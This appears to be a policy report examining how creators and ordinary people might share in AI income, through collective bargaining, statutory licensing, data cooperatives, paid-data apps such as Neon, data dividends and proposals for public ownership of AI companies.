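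The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let news publishers bargain jointly with dominant platforms, as Australia's news bargaining code encourages publishers there to do. RadicalxChange notes that the bill repeatedly passed the Senate Judiciary Committee with votes from both parties but never reached a vote of the full Senate. In 2026 the Trump administration's National AI Legislative Framework recommended that Congress let rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaching antitrust law. The recommendation protects nobody from a lawsuit unless Congress legislates, and RadicalxChange still treats an antitrust safe harbour as a change that has to be made.

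RadicalxChange says that an exemption wouldn't require anyone to settle whether AI training is fair use. Legislators could pass one without settling that question, but the price creators could negotiate would probably depend on the answer. Suppose 10,000 novelists lawfully agree to refuse any offer under $2,000 a book. If a court has ruled that a developer may buy a copy for $20 and train on it, the developer can ignore them. An arbitrator would need some reason to award more than $20, and a law that provided one would in effect be a levy.

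### Outsiders and substitutes

Outsiders can undo a lawful cooperative, as happened with tobacco. In the early 1920s a Kentucky cooperative signed up most of the region's burley tobacco and held some back to raise the price. Growers who hadn't joined sold their whole crop at the higher price and then planted more. The cooperative stopped marketing tobacco within a few years.

Hollywood unions largely avoid this problem within their own industry because their contracts apply to everyone who works on a covered production, whether or not they supported the strike. The problem remains outside the industry. SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, while many millions of people have posted videos of themselves talking. The writers' and actors' contracts also do not cover novelists, YouTubers, open-source programmers or data labellers abroad, and a developer that found studio films too expensive could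 turn to any of these groups.

Substitutes are a serious threat to anyone bargaining over general text. In the earlier worked example, a union gained little until it covered nearly all the contributors, and models trained on openly licensed text have matched some older models. Music societies are in a better position, since most professional songwriters belong to one and the societies represent each other's members abroad. But they license only the compositions, while record labels usually own the recordings and make their own deals.

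A buyer can also refuse to deal. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) counts such refusals among the signs of unequal power between intermediaries and the people who depend on them. A developer of a general model could similarly leave out one country's newspapers, but it would find it harder to leave out every country's if customers wanted answers about current events.

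### Making everyone pay

A statutory licence avoids the free-rider problem by taking the decision away from the parties. *Can statutory licensing fix the AI content crisis?* (Duque, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Under a compulsory licence, a public authority sets the terms and anyone who meets them can use the work, even if its author objects. Under an extended collective licence, a collecting society licenses all work in its field, including work by non-members who have not opted out.

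Germany has used a related method since the 1960s, a levy on recording equipment that compensates musicians for home copying. For AI training, the schemes are mostly proposals. In 2025 an Indian government committee suggested letting developers train on any work they had lawfully obtained, in return for royalties paid to a central body. Creators would have no right to refuse. A study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended statutory licensing for Europe, according to Duque. In the United States, the legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun proposed an opt-out combined with a levy on AI providers.

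American opposition also matters abroad. Duque reports that Indonesia promised, as part of a trade agreement with the United States, not to make technology companies pay for news. The Trump administration's preference for voluntary deals is consistent with its support for joint negotiation, which would let rights holders bargain together without requiring any developer to pay.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *When Fair Use Fails* (2025) proposes a narrow statutory licence as a fallback. It would cover only material that is demonstrably valuable for training, comes from someone likely to withdraw it if unpaid, and has proved impossible to license voluntarily. Owners could still opt out. This is a sensible way to keep useful material available at low cost, but it would pay people only if they might otherwise stop supplying data. It deliberately avoids paying contributors any rent,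 so it couldn't spread AI rents very far.

Compulsory payment could also help the largest developers. *Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Content Licensing* (Lemley and Noti-Victor, 2025) suggests that big AI firms may be buying licences they don't legally need because this raises their rivals' costs. OpenAI could easily pay a flat fee of $50 million, but a start-up could not. Charging a percentage of revenue, like GEMA's 30%, would avoid most of that problem.

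### Whether a society would pay ordinary contributors

Sag doubts that any collecting society for AI training could pay anyone beyond a few large companies. He compares it with ASCAP, the American music society, which can divide its income because it has data on which songs people play. Even so, ASCAP sends nothing to songwriters who earn less than $1 by direct deposit or $100 by cheque. AI training leaves no such record, so a society for language models would have to split its money equally among everyone with a claim, including people who had once written a social media post. Most shares would be too small to send, and the money would go to the large rights holders who already have deals. Sag thinks this would work more like a tax than a licence.

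The arithmetic supports him if the society includes everyone. A fund of $1 billion shared among 100 million people would pay them $10 each. That is more than ASCAP's minimum for a direct deposit, but ASCAP already has its members' details. By comparison, the reserve for administering the Anthropic settlement was about $41 a book.

If the society covered only books, with 500,000 titles, the same fund would instead pay $2,000 per title, and the society could send it as a flat amount, as the Anthropic settlement did. Wührl and colleagues likewise think that blanket licences could meet some financial aims without tracing influence. Detailed attribution matters more to people who want readers to know their names.

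Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible*, argued that developers exaggerate the difficulty of licensing by talking about the whole internet. Professional publishing has far fewer sellers. The Association of American Publishers, where Stratton was formerly a lawyer, has about 110 members, and a licence with one publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles. Dow Jones alone had reached AI agreements with nearly 4,000 news publishers by the end of 2024.

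Stratton's plan is a good answer to the claim that licensing is impossible, but it does little to answer the claim about who gets paid. It relies on contracts with companies, so authors' pay would depend on their publishing contracts, and reporters' pay on agreements like the one at *Le Monde*. The plan also wouldn't supply most of the text. By Stratton's figures, fifteen large news groups account for only 10–13% of the web addresses in three lists drawn from early training collections.

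Collecting societies for books, music and journalism could pay identifiable professionals if courts or legislators gave developers a reason to buy licences and the rules reserved a share for the people who did the work. Sag's objection holds for searches and casual posts, and even a successful negotiator would do better to put that money into a common fund.

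## Cases of data cooperatives and apps that pay for data

Several organisations have tried to sell data such as searches, posts and car journeys, which collecting societies would struggle to pay for. Some are cooperatives, some pay in digital tokens, and some are ordinary companies. The cooperatives and token pools seem to have earned their members very little from AI developers or anyone else. The best-documented payments come from an investor-owned company that records phone calls.

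### Drivers who pooled their trips

Hays Witt, a long-time organiser, and Matt Schumwinger founded Driver's Seat in 2019 as a cooperative for Americans who drive for Uber, Lyft and delivery apps. Its free app logged each driver's hours, mileage and pay, and showed which apps and times of day paid best. The cooperative planned to sell the pooled data to local and state governments to help them plan transport and enforce rules, according to DRK Foundation's *Driver's Seat*. Users could become members, who were entitled to a share of any profits and could sit on the elected board.

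By the end of 2022 the app had more than 5,000 users and had tracked over 5 million trips, according to Orchi's *Driver's Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers' Hands*, an article for the Rockefeller Foundation, which helped to fund the app. Drivers reported earning 13% more on average, but this is weak evidence because it relies on their own reports and Orchi doesn't compare them with similar drivers who didn't use the app. Even so, the advice could have been worth far more to drivers than the data. If it raised a driver's $30,000 income by only 3%, the driver would gain $900 a year. To pay 5,000 users that much, the cooperative would have had to sell $4.5 million of data every year.

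It had little chance of doing so. The app was available in more than 30 cities, so it averaged fewer than 170 users per city. Uber and Lyft hold complete records, and some cities, including New York and Chicago, already require them to hand over trip data. InovaCoop's *Driver's Seat*, a Brazilian case study, lists selling the data to pay members among the cooperative's challenges. In March 2024 the cooperative's entry in the Platform Co-op Directory gave its stage as "reflection and introspection" and its difficulties as finding funding and competing for market share.

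The cooperative's app continues as *WAO Driver's Seat*, a research project of the Worker's Algorithm Observatory at Princeton University. According to its listing, the app will always be free, and drivers can contribute to research by using it. Former users of the cooperative's app have to open new accounts, and the listing doesn't mention any share of profits.

Supporters can fairly reply that money from data sales was never the main aim. Mozilla Foundation's *Gig workers find solidarity through data* presents the cooperative as a way to give drivers access to information that the platforms keep to themselves. Pooled data can also help drivers win better rules. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that researchers built with a drivers' union in Colorado. The tool compares what passengers paid with what drivers received to show the platform's cut. Organisers said the results helped them win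 a 2024 state law that makes platforms disclose more about pay.

This is a good defence of pooling data, even on a small scale. A few dozen drivers' records can expose an unfair fare, whereas a planner or an AI developer usually wants many thousands. But Driver's Seat also promised its members a share of the profits, and it did not keep that promise.

### Health data that members give away

MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, has lasted much longer than Driver's Seat did, and it doesn't pay people for data. Anyone can open an account, store encrypted health records, and decide study by study whether researchers may use them. Account holders can also join the cooperative and vote at its general assembly. Members elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests.

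MIDATA's *My Data* says that its cooperatives "work best without financial incentives", and compares them with blood donation. The cooperatives reinvest any surplus in the platform. MIDATA was still active in 2026, and a suicide-prevention app connected to it had recently won a Swiss medical award.

Salus Coop, which began in Catalonia in 2017, licenses its members' data only for health research by bodies such as universities and public institutions, which must make the results available free of charge. A commercial AI developer couldn't buy access on these terms. Members can withdraw their consent at any time.

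Neither cooperative tried to share income, so neither has failed at it. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz (2021), in *Embedding European values in data governance*, argue more broadly for pools of this kind, which they call public data commons, and against treating data as a commodity. Such a pool can help medicine and give its members control over their records, but it doesn't give them a share of AI rents. A drug company or AI developer may still profit from published research that relied on those records.

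### Pools that pay in tokens

Streamr, a project that began in Finland and Switzerland, built software for selling data and dividing the proceeds automatically. Streamr uses "data union" for any group that sells data together, whether or not the group can threaten to withhold that data. The software paid members of a data union in DATA, Streamr's own *token*, which is a digital coin that an organisation issues and that people can trade on exchanges. The system launched fully in October 2020 (The Daily Hodl, 2020).

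The largest of these unions was Swash. Members installed a browser extension and chose which websites it should ignore. Swash sold the pooled browsing data, kept a small percentage and split the rest equally among members, according to Streamr's *Case Study — Swash*. Streamr's *The Data Unions upgrade is live* reported over 14,000 members at the time of a software upgrade. To pay each of them even $5 a month, Swash would have needed sales of $840,000 a year after its fee.

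Streamr later tried to raise money for a separate body that would provide the technology for data unions. Streamr's *An update on Data Unions and first look at Rail* reports that the project paused this effort because the business case had "not been strong enough to attract venture capital". It decided to adapt the payment software for other uses, such as loyalty schemes.

By mid-2026 Streamr itself was struggling, and its core team was working without pay. Streamr (2026) reports that the large exchange Binance stopped trading its token, DATA, early in the year and that KuCoin and Gate.io followed. Members who had kept their earnings in DATA would find them much harder to sell, regardless of what their browsing data was worth.

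The San Francisco start-up Vana launched rDataDAO, a data pool for Reddit users, in 2024, soon after Reddit began selling their posts to Google. Vana set up the pool as a *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, whose token holders vote on what it does. According to The Cryptonomist (2024), more than 140,000 people signed up in the first week. rDataDAO's *Tokenomics* counts 141,000 people who expressed interest and 21,000 who uploaded their data. The pool gave out 20 million of its 30 million tokens based on *karma*, the points Reddit users collect when others like their posts.

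In April 2025, rDataDAO's *Approve Data License Sale to Flower AI (VRC-15 Compliant)* asked members to license part of the pool's dataset to Flower AI, an AI developer, for training an open model called COLLECTIVE-1, and 99.4% of the votes were in favour. The licence was to be non-exclusive, revocable, limited in time and purpose, and open to public inspection. The proposal gave no price. It set aside the proceeds for running costs, finding more data and possible rewards for contributors, which would be decided in a separate vote.

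This is about the closest that a member-run pool has come to selling data for AI training, but it is weak evidence of the data's market price because Flower AI was building the model with Vana. An independent buyer would probably have paid very little. Reddit gets about 80 cents a year from Google per daily user. At that rate, the data of 21,000 people would bring in about $17,000 a year, and Reddit could offer the same buyer everyone's posts.

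Vana has grown well beyond Reddit. It had more than a million contributors, according to MIT's news office (Winn, *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*), and VDataDAO (2025), a pool for Instagram posts, announced over 50,000 members. But much of what the pools can earn comes from Vana rather than from buyers of data. Vana's *DataDAO Rewards* describes a fund that starts at 0.5% of Vana's token supply and rises as the network grows. The number of contributors makes up only a fifth of the score that decides a pool's share. The guide's first tip for getting more is to put $10,000–50,000 into the market for the pool's token.

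A token could in principle work like a share in a company, with a price that reflects expected income from data. If there is little income to share, the price depends mostly on what the next trader will pay. Early contributors can still profit, but their gains then come from later buyers of the token, not from AI companies.

### Apps that pay cash

In a 2014 trial, Datacoup, a New York start-up, paid people $8 a month for access to their social media accounts and the record of their purchases on a bank card. It hoped to charge companies for the trends it found in the data, so at first it was in effect subsidising the payments. It closed in 2019.

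Neon, which Alex Kiam launched in September 2025, pays people for recordings of their phone calls and sells those to AI developers. At launch, users earned 15 cents a minute, or 30 cents if the other person also used the app, up to $30 a day, according to Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls*. Neon advertised earnings of hundreds or even thousands of dollars a year. At 15 cents a minute, earning $1,000 a year takes about 18 minutes of calls a day, so talkative people could earn that much. The higher rate comes to $18 an hour, more than the median American data labeller earns.

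Within eight days Neon was the second most popular free app in Apple's US store. Soon afterwards TechCrunch reporters found that they could access other users' phone numbers, transcripts and recordings. Some of the transcripts seemed to come from conversations that users had secretly recorded in person. Kiam admitted to Aiello (2026), in *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?*, that the company had never hired anyone to test whether outsiders could break in. He shut down the servers, and users couldn't withdraw their earnings while the app was offline (Engadget, *Viral app Neon vows to return*).

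The app came back in early November 2025 after a security review. At launch, Neon claimed to record only the user's side of a call unless both people had the app, according to 9to5Mac's *Neon app to sell your audio calls says it will return*. The app now records only when everyone on the call is a consenting user. In March 2026 Neon announced that it had licensed more than 400,000 hours of audio to five AI labs since January, had made over 100,000 payments to users, and had raised nearly $27 million in total from investors and lenders.

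Neon hasn't published what the labs pay or what a typical user earns, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If it still paid two speakers 30 cents a minute each, an hour of conversation would cost it $36. At that rate, 400,000 hours would cost $14.4 million, an average of $144 per payment. The true average is probably lower, because the 400,000 figure may count an hour once for each lab that licenses it.

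Even so, these are meaningful payments for ordinary people's data, and no cooperative or token pool described here has matched them. They are much more like a wage than a return on an asset, because users are paid by the minute for making new recordings and the published terms mention no further payment if a lab's voice assistant becomes very profitable.

### What people ask for their data

Estimates of the price of personal data vary widely depending on how researchers ask the question. *Your Browsing Behavior for a Big Mac* (Carrascal et al., 2013) reports auctions among 168 web users in Spain, who named a price for a piece of information while they browsed. The lowest bidder sold it at the second-lowest price, so nobody gained by exaggerating. The typical price was about €7 for browsing information and about €25 for facts such as age and address.

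Surveys that don't involve real sales tend to show a wider spread of prices. In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans and found that the median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but wanted $80 a month to give it up. Prince and Wallsten (2020) asked people in six countries to choose between services that shared more or less about them, and estimated that people wanted about $8.44 a month for sharing their bank balance and $1.82 for sharing their location.

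*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) reports a field experiment that helps explain the gap between $5 and $80. The researchers gave shoppers at an American mall either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that linked purchases to their name, then let them swap. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52% kept it, but only about 10% of those who started with the tracked card gave up $2 to switch. People valued privacy much more when they already had it, even though both groups had the same choice.

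Some proposals would make contributors the legal owners of their data. Ownership would probably raise the price people ask, much as starting with the anonymous card did, but it wouldn't make the data more useful to a buyer.

Buyers usually offer far less than people ask. In 2013 the *Financial Times* found that data brokers charged about $0.50 per thousand people for basic facts such as age, sex and location. That is a twentieth of a cent per person, while people in Spain asked for €25 for similar facts. The comparison exaggerates the gap because a broker can sell the same record many times, but even a thousand sales of one person's record would bring in only 50 cents.

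People also give data away much more readily than their asking prices suggest, especially when it is about someone else. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, asked MIT students for their friends' email addresses. Offering a free pizza made the students considerably more likely to give real ones, whatever they had said about privacy. Some Neon users handed over much more than email addresses, secretly recording people for 15 or 30 cents a minute.

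A company can therefore buy data for less than the average asking price, because it needs only the people who mind sharing their data least. People who would want $80 a month stay out, and the company has no need to raise its price to attract them. A lab that needs a representative sample of voices or medical histories may have to pay more, because it needs some of those people too.

### The European law on data cooperatives

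The European Union has tried to help such organisations by making them easier to trust. Its Data Governance Act, which took effect in September 2023, sets rules for *data intermediaries*, services that connect people or firms who hold data with those who want to use it. The Act also covers services that help people earn money from their data (Powar, Janssen and colleagues, 2025, *From policy to practice in data governance and responsible data stewardship*).

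The Act defines the services of a data cooperative without creating a new type of company, so a cooperative can take any legal form national law allows. Its members must be individuals, one-person businesses or small and medium-sized firms. Its main aims must be to help them exercise their rights over data, let them discuss which uses would suit them, and negotiate terms for them before they agree to anything.

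Like other intermediaries, a cooperative must notify a national authority before it starts and run the service through a separate legal entity. It can't use members' data for its own purposes. If Neon operated in Europe, these rules probably wouldn't apply to its model, because the Act exempts firms that collect data, add substantial value to it and license the result without connecting the people who supply the data with those who use it.

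The definition lets a cooperative negotiate, but each member must consent to the use of their personal data and can withdraw that consent. This protects members but makes it harder for the cooperative to promise a developer a complete and lasting dataset. The Act doesn't oblige developers to negotiate, and it doesn't change competition law, so a cooperative of self-employed people gets no new protection when it sets a price.

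Few organisations have registered under the EU's Data Governance Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to merge it into the Data Act, make registration voluntary for intermediaries and relax the requirement for a separate legal entity. Lighter rules would save a small cooperative some money, but neither Driver's Seat nor Streamr named compliance costs among its difficulties. Both lacked funding, and neither had to follow the European rules when it got into trouble.

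### Which obstacles AI demand removes

These histories point to six obstacles, and demand from AI developers changes some of them much more than others.

| Obstacle | Clearest case | Does AI demand remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little income per member | Swash | Partly, for new recordings and expert data |
| Costly recruitment | Reddit pool | No |
| Few buyers | Driver's Seat | Mostly, for data that labs want |
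| Same data available elsewhere | Reddit pool | Only for private or new data |
| Security lapses | Neon | No, and the data may be more sensitive |
| Speculation in tokens | Streamr, Vana's pools | No |

The biggest change is from many small buyers to a few large ones. Driver's Seat had to persuade one city government after another, while Neon signed up five AI labs in about three months. A few labs that each spend millions are much easier and cheaper to serve. Powar and colleagues describe Device Analyzer, an app that supplied researchers with data on how people used their phones. Staff had to transfer sensitive data by hand and arrange a contract with each institution, which kept the project small, and it has since shut down.

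AI demand helps sellers of data less when developers can get the same data elsewhere. *From Scraping to Ethical Sharing* (2026) notes that a substantial share of training datasets still relies on large-scale copying from the web. A pool of public posts competes with those free copies and with the licence the platform itself sells. Private data is harder to copy. *The Economics of AI Training Data* estimates that models have used less than 0.01% of the world's available data, and that most of the rest sits in company databases or behind logins. One of that paper's two authors runs Vana, and plenty of the unused data is surely worthless for training. Still, Neon's sales show that labs will pay for at least one kind of private data, natural conversation.

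Recruitment remains difficult. About 85% of the people who showed interest in the Reddit pool never uploaded anything, although uploading was free. Jia and colleagues suggest starting with what a buyer needs. A matching service would test small samples of data on a small model, estimate which combination of sources would most improve a particular task, and assemble a temporary data union from the people who hold them. This would avoid recruiting thousands of members whose data nobody wants, but it would also leave most people out, a drawback if the aim is to spread AI rents widely.

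Security matters more as the data becomes more personal. A leak of Reddit posts reveals little that wasn't already public, but a leak of phone calls can harm people who never joined. Neon could afford outside experts and a new chief technology officer because investors backed it. Cooperatives have much more trouble raising money. Driver's Seat depended on foundations and investors with social aims. *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (Axios, 2021) also describes a New York drivers' cooperative that had raised about $300,000, mostly by borrowing, compared with Neon's $27 million.

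A cooperative that recorded its members' calls could sell to the same five labs and pay its members whatever margin Neon now keeps for its investors. It would need a few million dollars for security and recruitment before its first sale, and a public lender or a large union could supply that money more easily than the members could. Because millions of other people can produce the same kind of data by talking, the members' extra income would come mainly from the middleman's profit, and it would last only as long as the labs wanted more conversation.

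## Proposals for data dividends and public ownership of AI

Cooperatives and apps must find sellers one at a time, but a government can pay everyone at once. Since 2019, politicians, academics and AI companies have proposed ways to share AI income this widely. Their proposals rest on three claims: that people deserve payment because developers used their data, that the use of their data makes them part-owners, and that the public should own part of AI regardless of who supplied the data.

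Suppose a model was trained on books by a Finnish novelist and an American novelist, and an American fisherman has never written anything. Payments for data would go to the two novelists, as would ownership shares based on data. If the American public owned the model, the fisherman and the American novelist would have equal shares, and the Finnish novelist would get nothing.

### Dividends that never arrived

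In February 2019 California's new governor, Gavin Newsom, told the legislature that consumers should share in the wealth companies make from their data, and that he had asked his staff to develop a "data dividend". He did not specify a tax or an amount, and he never put a detailed plan before the legislature.

One obstacle was that the payments would probably have been small. Facebook made a profit of about $22 billion in 2018 and had 2.3 billion monthly users, so sharing out its entire profit would have given each user less than $10. Users in the United States and Canada brought in more revenue, about $112 each, but a 10% tax on that would have paid them only $11 a year. Privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation also disliked the idea, because they see privacy as a right rather than something to sell.

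Andrew Yang, who had run for president on a promise of $1,000 a month for every adult, started the Data Dividend Project in June 2020. He wanted to sign up a million people and use California's new privacy law to bargain with technology companies for payments that would go only to members, but the project never paid a dividend. The law doesn't require companies to pay for data. A company that received a million requests to stop selling data could just stop, and Facebook maintained that it sold advertising, not data.

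The computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier proposed an "AI dividend" in Politico in 2023. Large companies would pay a small fee for each word or image their models generated, and the US Commerce Department would regularly divide the fund equally among residents. Raghavan and Schneier justified the payment on the grounds that the models are trained on everyone's data, but a fisherman would receive as much as a novelist, so nobody would have to trace whose data mattered.

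A fee of a hundredth of a cent per word sounds tiny but can be much larger than the price of AI text. For the fee to fund $100 a year for each resident, companies would have to generate a million words per resident annually. That may be possible now that AI agents write so much, but the fee would add $100 to the price of a million words, for which Meta charges about $2 by Tunguz's figures. For a model twenty times as expensive, the fee would raise the price from about $40 to about $140. People would then use AI less, and the fund would collect less than planned. The fee would also take money from firms that earn no rent, while a firm that sells a few very valuable words, such as the design of a drug, would pay almost nothing. No government has adopted the idea.

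### The profit share that Anthropic discussed

An early proposal to make contributors part-owners came from inside an AI company. RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* describes a 2021 internal Anthropic memo that became public as an exhibit in the *Bartz* piracy case. Under the memo's scheme, people who produced data would receive a share of a model's profits in proportion to their contributions. The aim was "a quasi-market equilibrium designed to artfully counter the concentration of wealth". This account credits the memo to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but RadicalxChange's other account differs on who wrote it. The memo is probably best read as an idea senior staff discussed, not as company policy.

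Andy Jones, a researcher at the company, compared the economics of training data to those of farming and forestry, where many people supply something essential and market structures stop any one buyer from taking all the value. But farmers grow a new crop every year, while a developer needs to copy a novel only once.

RadicalxChange sees the memo as support for treating data as labour, although a share of profits looks more like a return on capital. The scheme would need contribution scores, which are unreliable for individual works. It would also need a definition of profit, which can determine whether contributors receive anything. The humorist Art Buchwald was entitled to a share of the net profit on *Coming to America*, a 1988 comedy that took nearly $300 million at the box office, but Paramount's accounts showed no net profit. A judge found parts of the studio's formula unconscionable.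 Contributors to an AI model would face the same problem, because the company can charge research, chips and salaries to whichever model it chooses.

Anthropic never built the scheme. The memo warned that it "might not work itself out due to collective action problems or blunt government action". RadicalxChange takes this to mean that no company can afford to pay for data while its competitors train on the same material for free.

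That explains well why companies avoid licence fees, which they have to pay up front, but it explains less well why they would avoid a profit share. Suppose a company would be worth $100 billion with no obligations to contributors, and it sells investors a $10 billion stake. The investors get 10%. If contributors have a right to a tenth of all future profits, the company is worth $90 billion and the investors will want about 11%. The founders would dislike this, but it would not ruin them. Promising contributors half the profits would be much more serious, because the investors would then want 20%.

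### Alaska's fund

The usual precedent for public ownership is Alaska. The state owns the oil under its North Slope, and in 1976 voters amended the constitution to save at least a quarter of the royalties. Managers invest the money in shares, bonds and property around the world. Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend to residents, whether or not they have any connection to the oil industry.

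Alaska's Permanent Fund holds more than $89 billion and paid $1,000 a person in 2025, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The fund's holdings come to roughly $120,000 for each of the state's 740,000 or so residents. Alaska draws about 5% of the fund a year, which would be about $6,000 each if the state spent it all on cheques, but legislators spend most of it on public services. In 2016 the governor halved the dividend to help balance the budget, and the following year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the rest.

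The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, and bought more than three times as much. The fund has preserved public wealth very well, but the size of the dividend depends on politicians' choices each year.

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced his bill in June 2026. Any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would have to give half its shares to a national fund, as a one-time tax. Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part within 90 days, so that the public would own half of only that part. New companies would owe the tax when they reached the threshold.

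Sanders estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion and says that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million people. The bill would also let the government spend the money on health care, education and housing, but $1,000 cheques would leave about $10 billion a year for these.

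The table applies the same 5% payout to a much smaller stake, 5% of OpenAI, and shows what happens to both if share prices fall. It values OpenAI at $850 billion, the figure in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

| Public stake | Initial value | Yearly payment per person | After prices halve | After prices fall by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all large AI companies | $7tn | $1,030 | $515 | $206 |
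| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5bn | $6 | $3 | $1 |

The fund would hold half of the companies' shares and so bear half of any loss in their value, although Sanders's summary states that the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on $1,000 a year would notice the loss. Alaska has much less of this problem because it spreads its money over thousands of companies.

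The fund also needs cash, which it can get from its shares only through dividends or sales. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because the other shareholders would get as much as the fund. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell a twentieth of its shares each year. After ten years it would own 30% of the companies instead of 50%, and the payment would have dropped to about $620 unless share prices had risen. Selling shares would also conflict with the bill's other aim of using the public's votes to control the companies.

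A $7 trillion fund implies companies worth about $14 trillion, of which OpenAI would be only about 6%. Much of the rest would have to come from other kinds of business, and the tax also covers AI data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. Sanders justifies the bill by the books, songs and conversations that went into AI models. A company that builds data centres hasn't trained models on this material, though its profits arguably depend on models that were trained on it. Even so, a tax on the whole industry fits the claim that the public should own part of AI better than the claim that contributors should.

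The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress and reports that Sanders himself didn't expect it to. He introduced it ahead of the midterm elections, when worry about AI and jobs was becoming a campaign issue. Roughly 70% of US college students saw AI as a threat to their prospects, but this doesn't show that they wanted the government to own half of OpenAI.

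### Stakes that companies offer

In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI called the ideas in the document "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered grants of up to $100,000 to people who would develop them.

OpenAI has reportedly discussed a more specific plan in private with White House officials for more than a year. It would start the fund with a donated stake of 1–5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. In *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) asks whether the government could then regulate OpenAI impartially. President Trump has also wanted Americans to hold shares in AI companies, but Stan points out that no legal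 mechanism exists for distributing them.

As the table shows, a 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each American about $6 a year. Other companies would have to make similar gifts for the payments to be noticeable. According to The Next Web, Sanders dismissed a voluntary offer of "5 per cent of our profits" as an attempt to buy off the public. A share of profits is also worth less than an equal stake in the company while the company spends all its earnings on growth.

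In October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund that did not require government action. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to it, subject to stockholder approval. The board can add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the value reached three times the baseline, the fund could hold up to 13% if each rise is measured from the baseline, or 9% if each is measured from the previous step. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that this brings the shares promised to the public good to roughly 20%, including gifts by the founders and employees.

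The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and nobody outside Anthropic has a right to its money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic hasn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or benefit from it. It might make large donations to charities or direct payments to "specific populations", perhaps workers who lose their jobs to AI. A displaced copywriter could receive much more from such a fund than from an equal dividend, but neither she nor the novelists whose books trained Claude could sue if the fund spent the money on something else.

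The fund weakens the excuse that a company must wait for its competitors before giving contributors a stake. A company that can give away 5% of its shares just before a stock market listing could presumably have given contributors a similar stake on its own.

### Prices that owners set themselves

RadicalxChange would give the public a different kind of stake, through *partial common ownership*. Posner and Weyl set out the mechanism in *Radical Markets*. The holder of an asset announces a price for it, pays the public a fixed percentage of that price each year, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. No official needs to value the asset, because a high price raises the holder's fee and a low one makes a forced sale more likely.

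Suppose a model is worth $1 billion to the company that runs it, and the annual fee is 5% of the price the company announces. Announcing the full $1 billion would cost the company $50 million a year. Announcing $600 million would save it $20 million a year, but a competitor could then buy the model for $400 million less than it is worth to the company.

The company's incentive to announce an honest price depends on how likely a sale is. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone would pay the honest price. Raising the price by a dollar then adds five cents to the company's fees and, on average, five cents to its sale proceeds, so it has no reason to overstate or understate the price. If the chance is only 1%, the company gains by announcing a low price. A low chance of sale seems more likely for the most advanced models, since few firms have the chips and engineers to run them.

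The fee could also discourage improvements. If the company made its model worth $100 million more and reported the increase honestly, it would pay another $5 million every year. A forced sale could put a powerful model in the hands of a buyer with weaker safeguards, so a regulator would have to approve buyers. That would leave fewer of them and make it even safer for the company to set a low price. The mechanism works better for assets that many people could use, such as land or radio frequencies. No AI company holds its models on these terms.

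### Who would control the public's shares

Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate the members from a list Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than four seats. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and these aims will often conflict. A president whose party held four seats would have great influence over companies that millions of people use to find information.

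Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, reports two objections from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The first is that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. The second is that a government with a large stake in a company has a financial interest in how it regulates that company.

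Sanders argues that AI, like Alaska's oil industry, rests on a public resource. But Alaska had legal title to its oil, while individual authors own the copyright in most recent books and nobody owns the rest of what people know. The analogy therefore works better as an argument about fairness than about property.

Owning half the shares in AI companies would increase a conflict of interest the government already has. It takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it gains whenever AI companies do well. With half the shares, it would get about 60%. If a safety rule delayed a new model and AI share prices fell by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payout would drop by $35 billion. Norway avoids most of this conflict by investing only abroad and holding no more than a tenth of any company. Taxing AI profits, as Senator Elizabeth Warren and others suggest, would also raise money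 without giving officials a vote in the companies.

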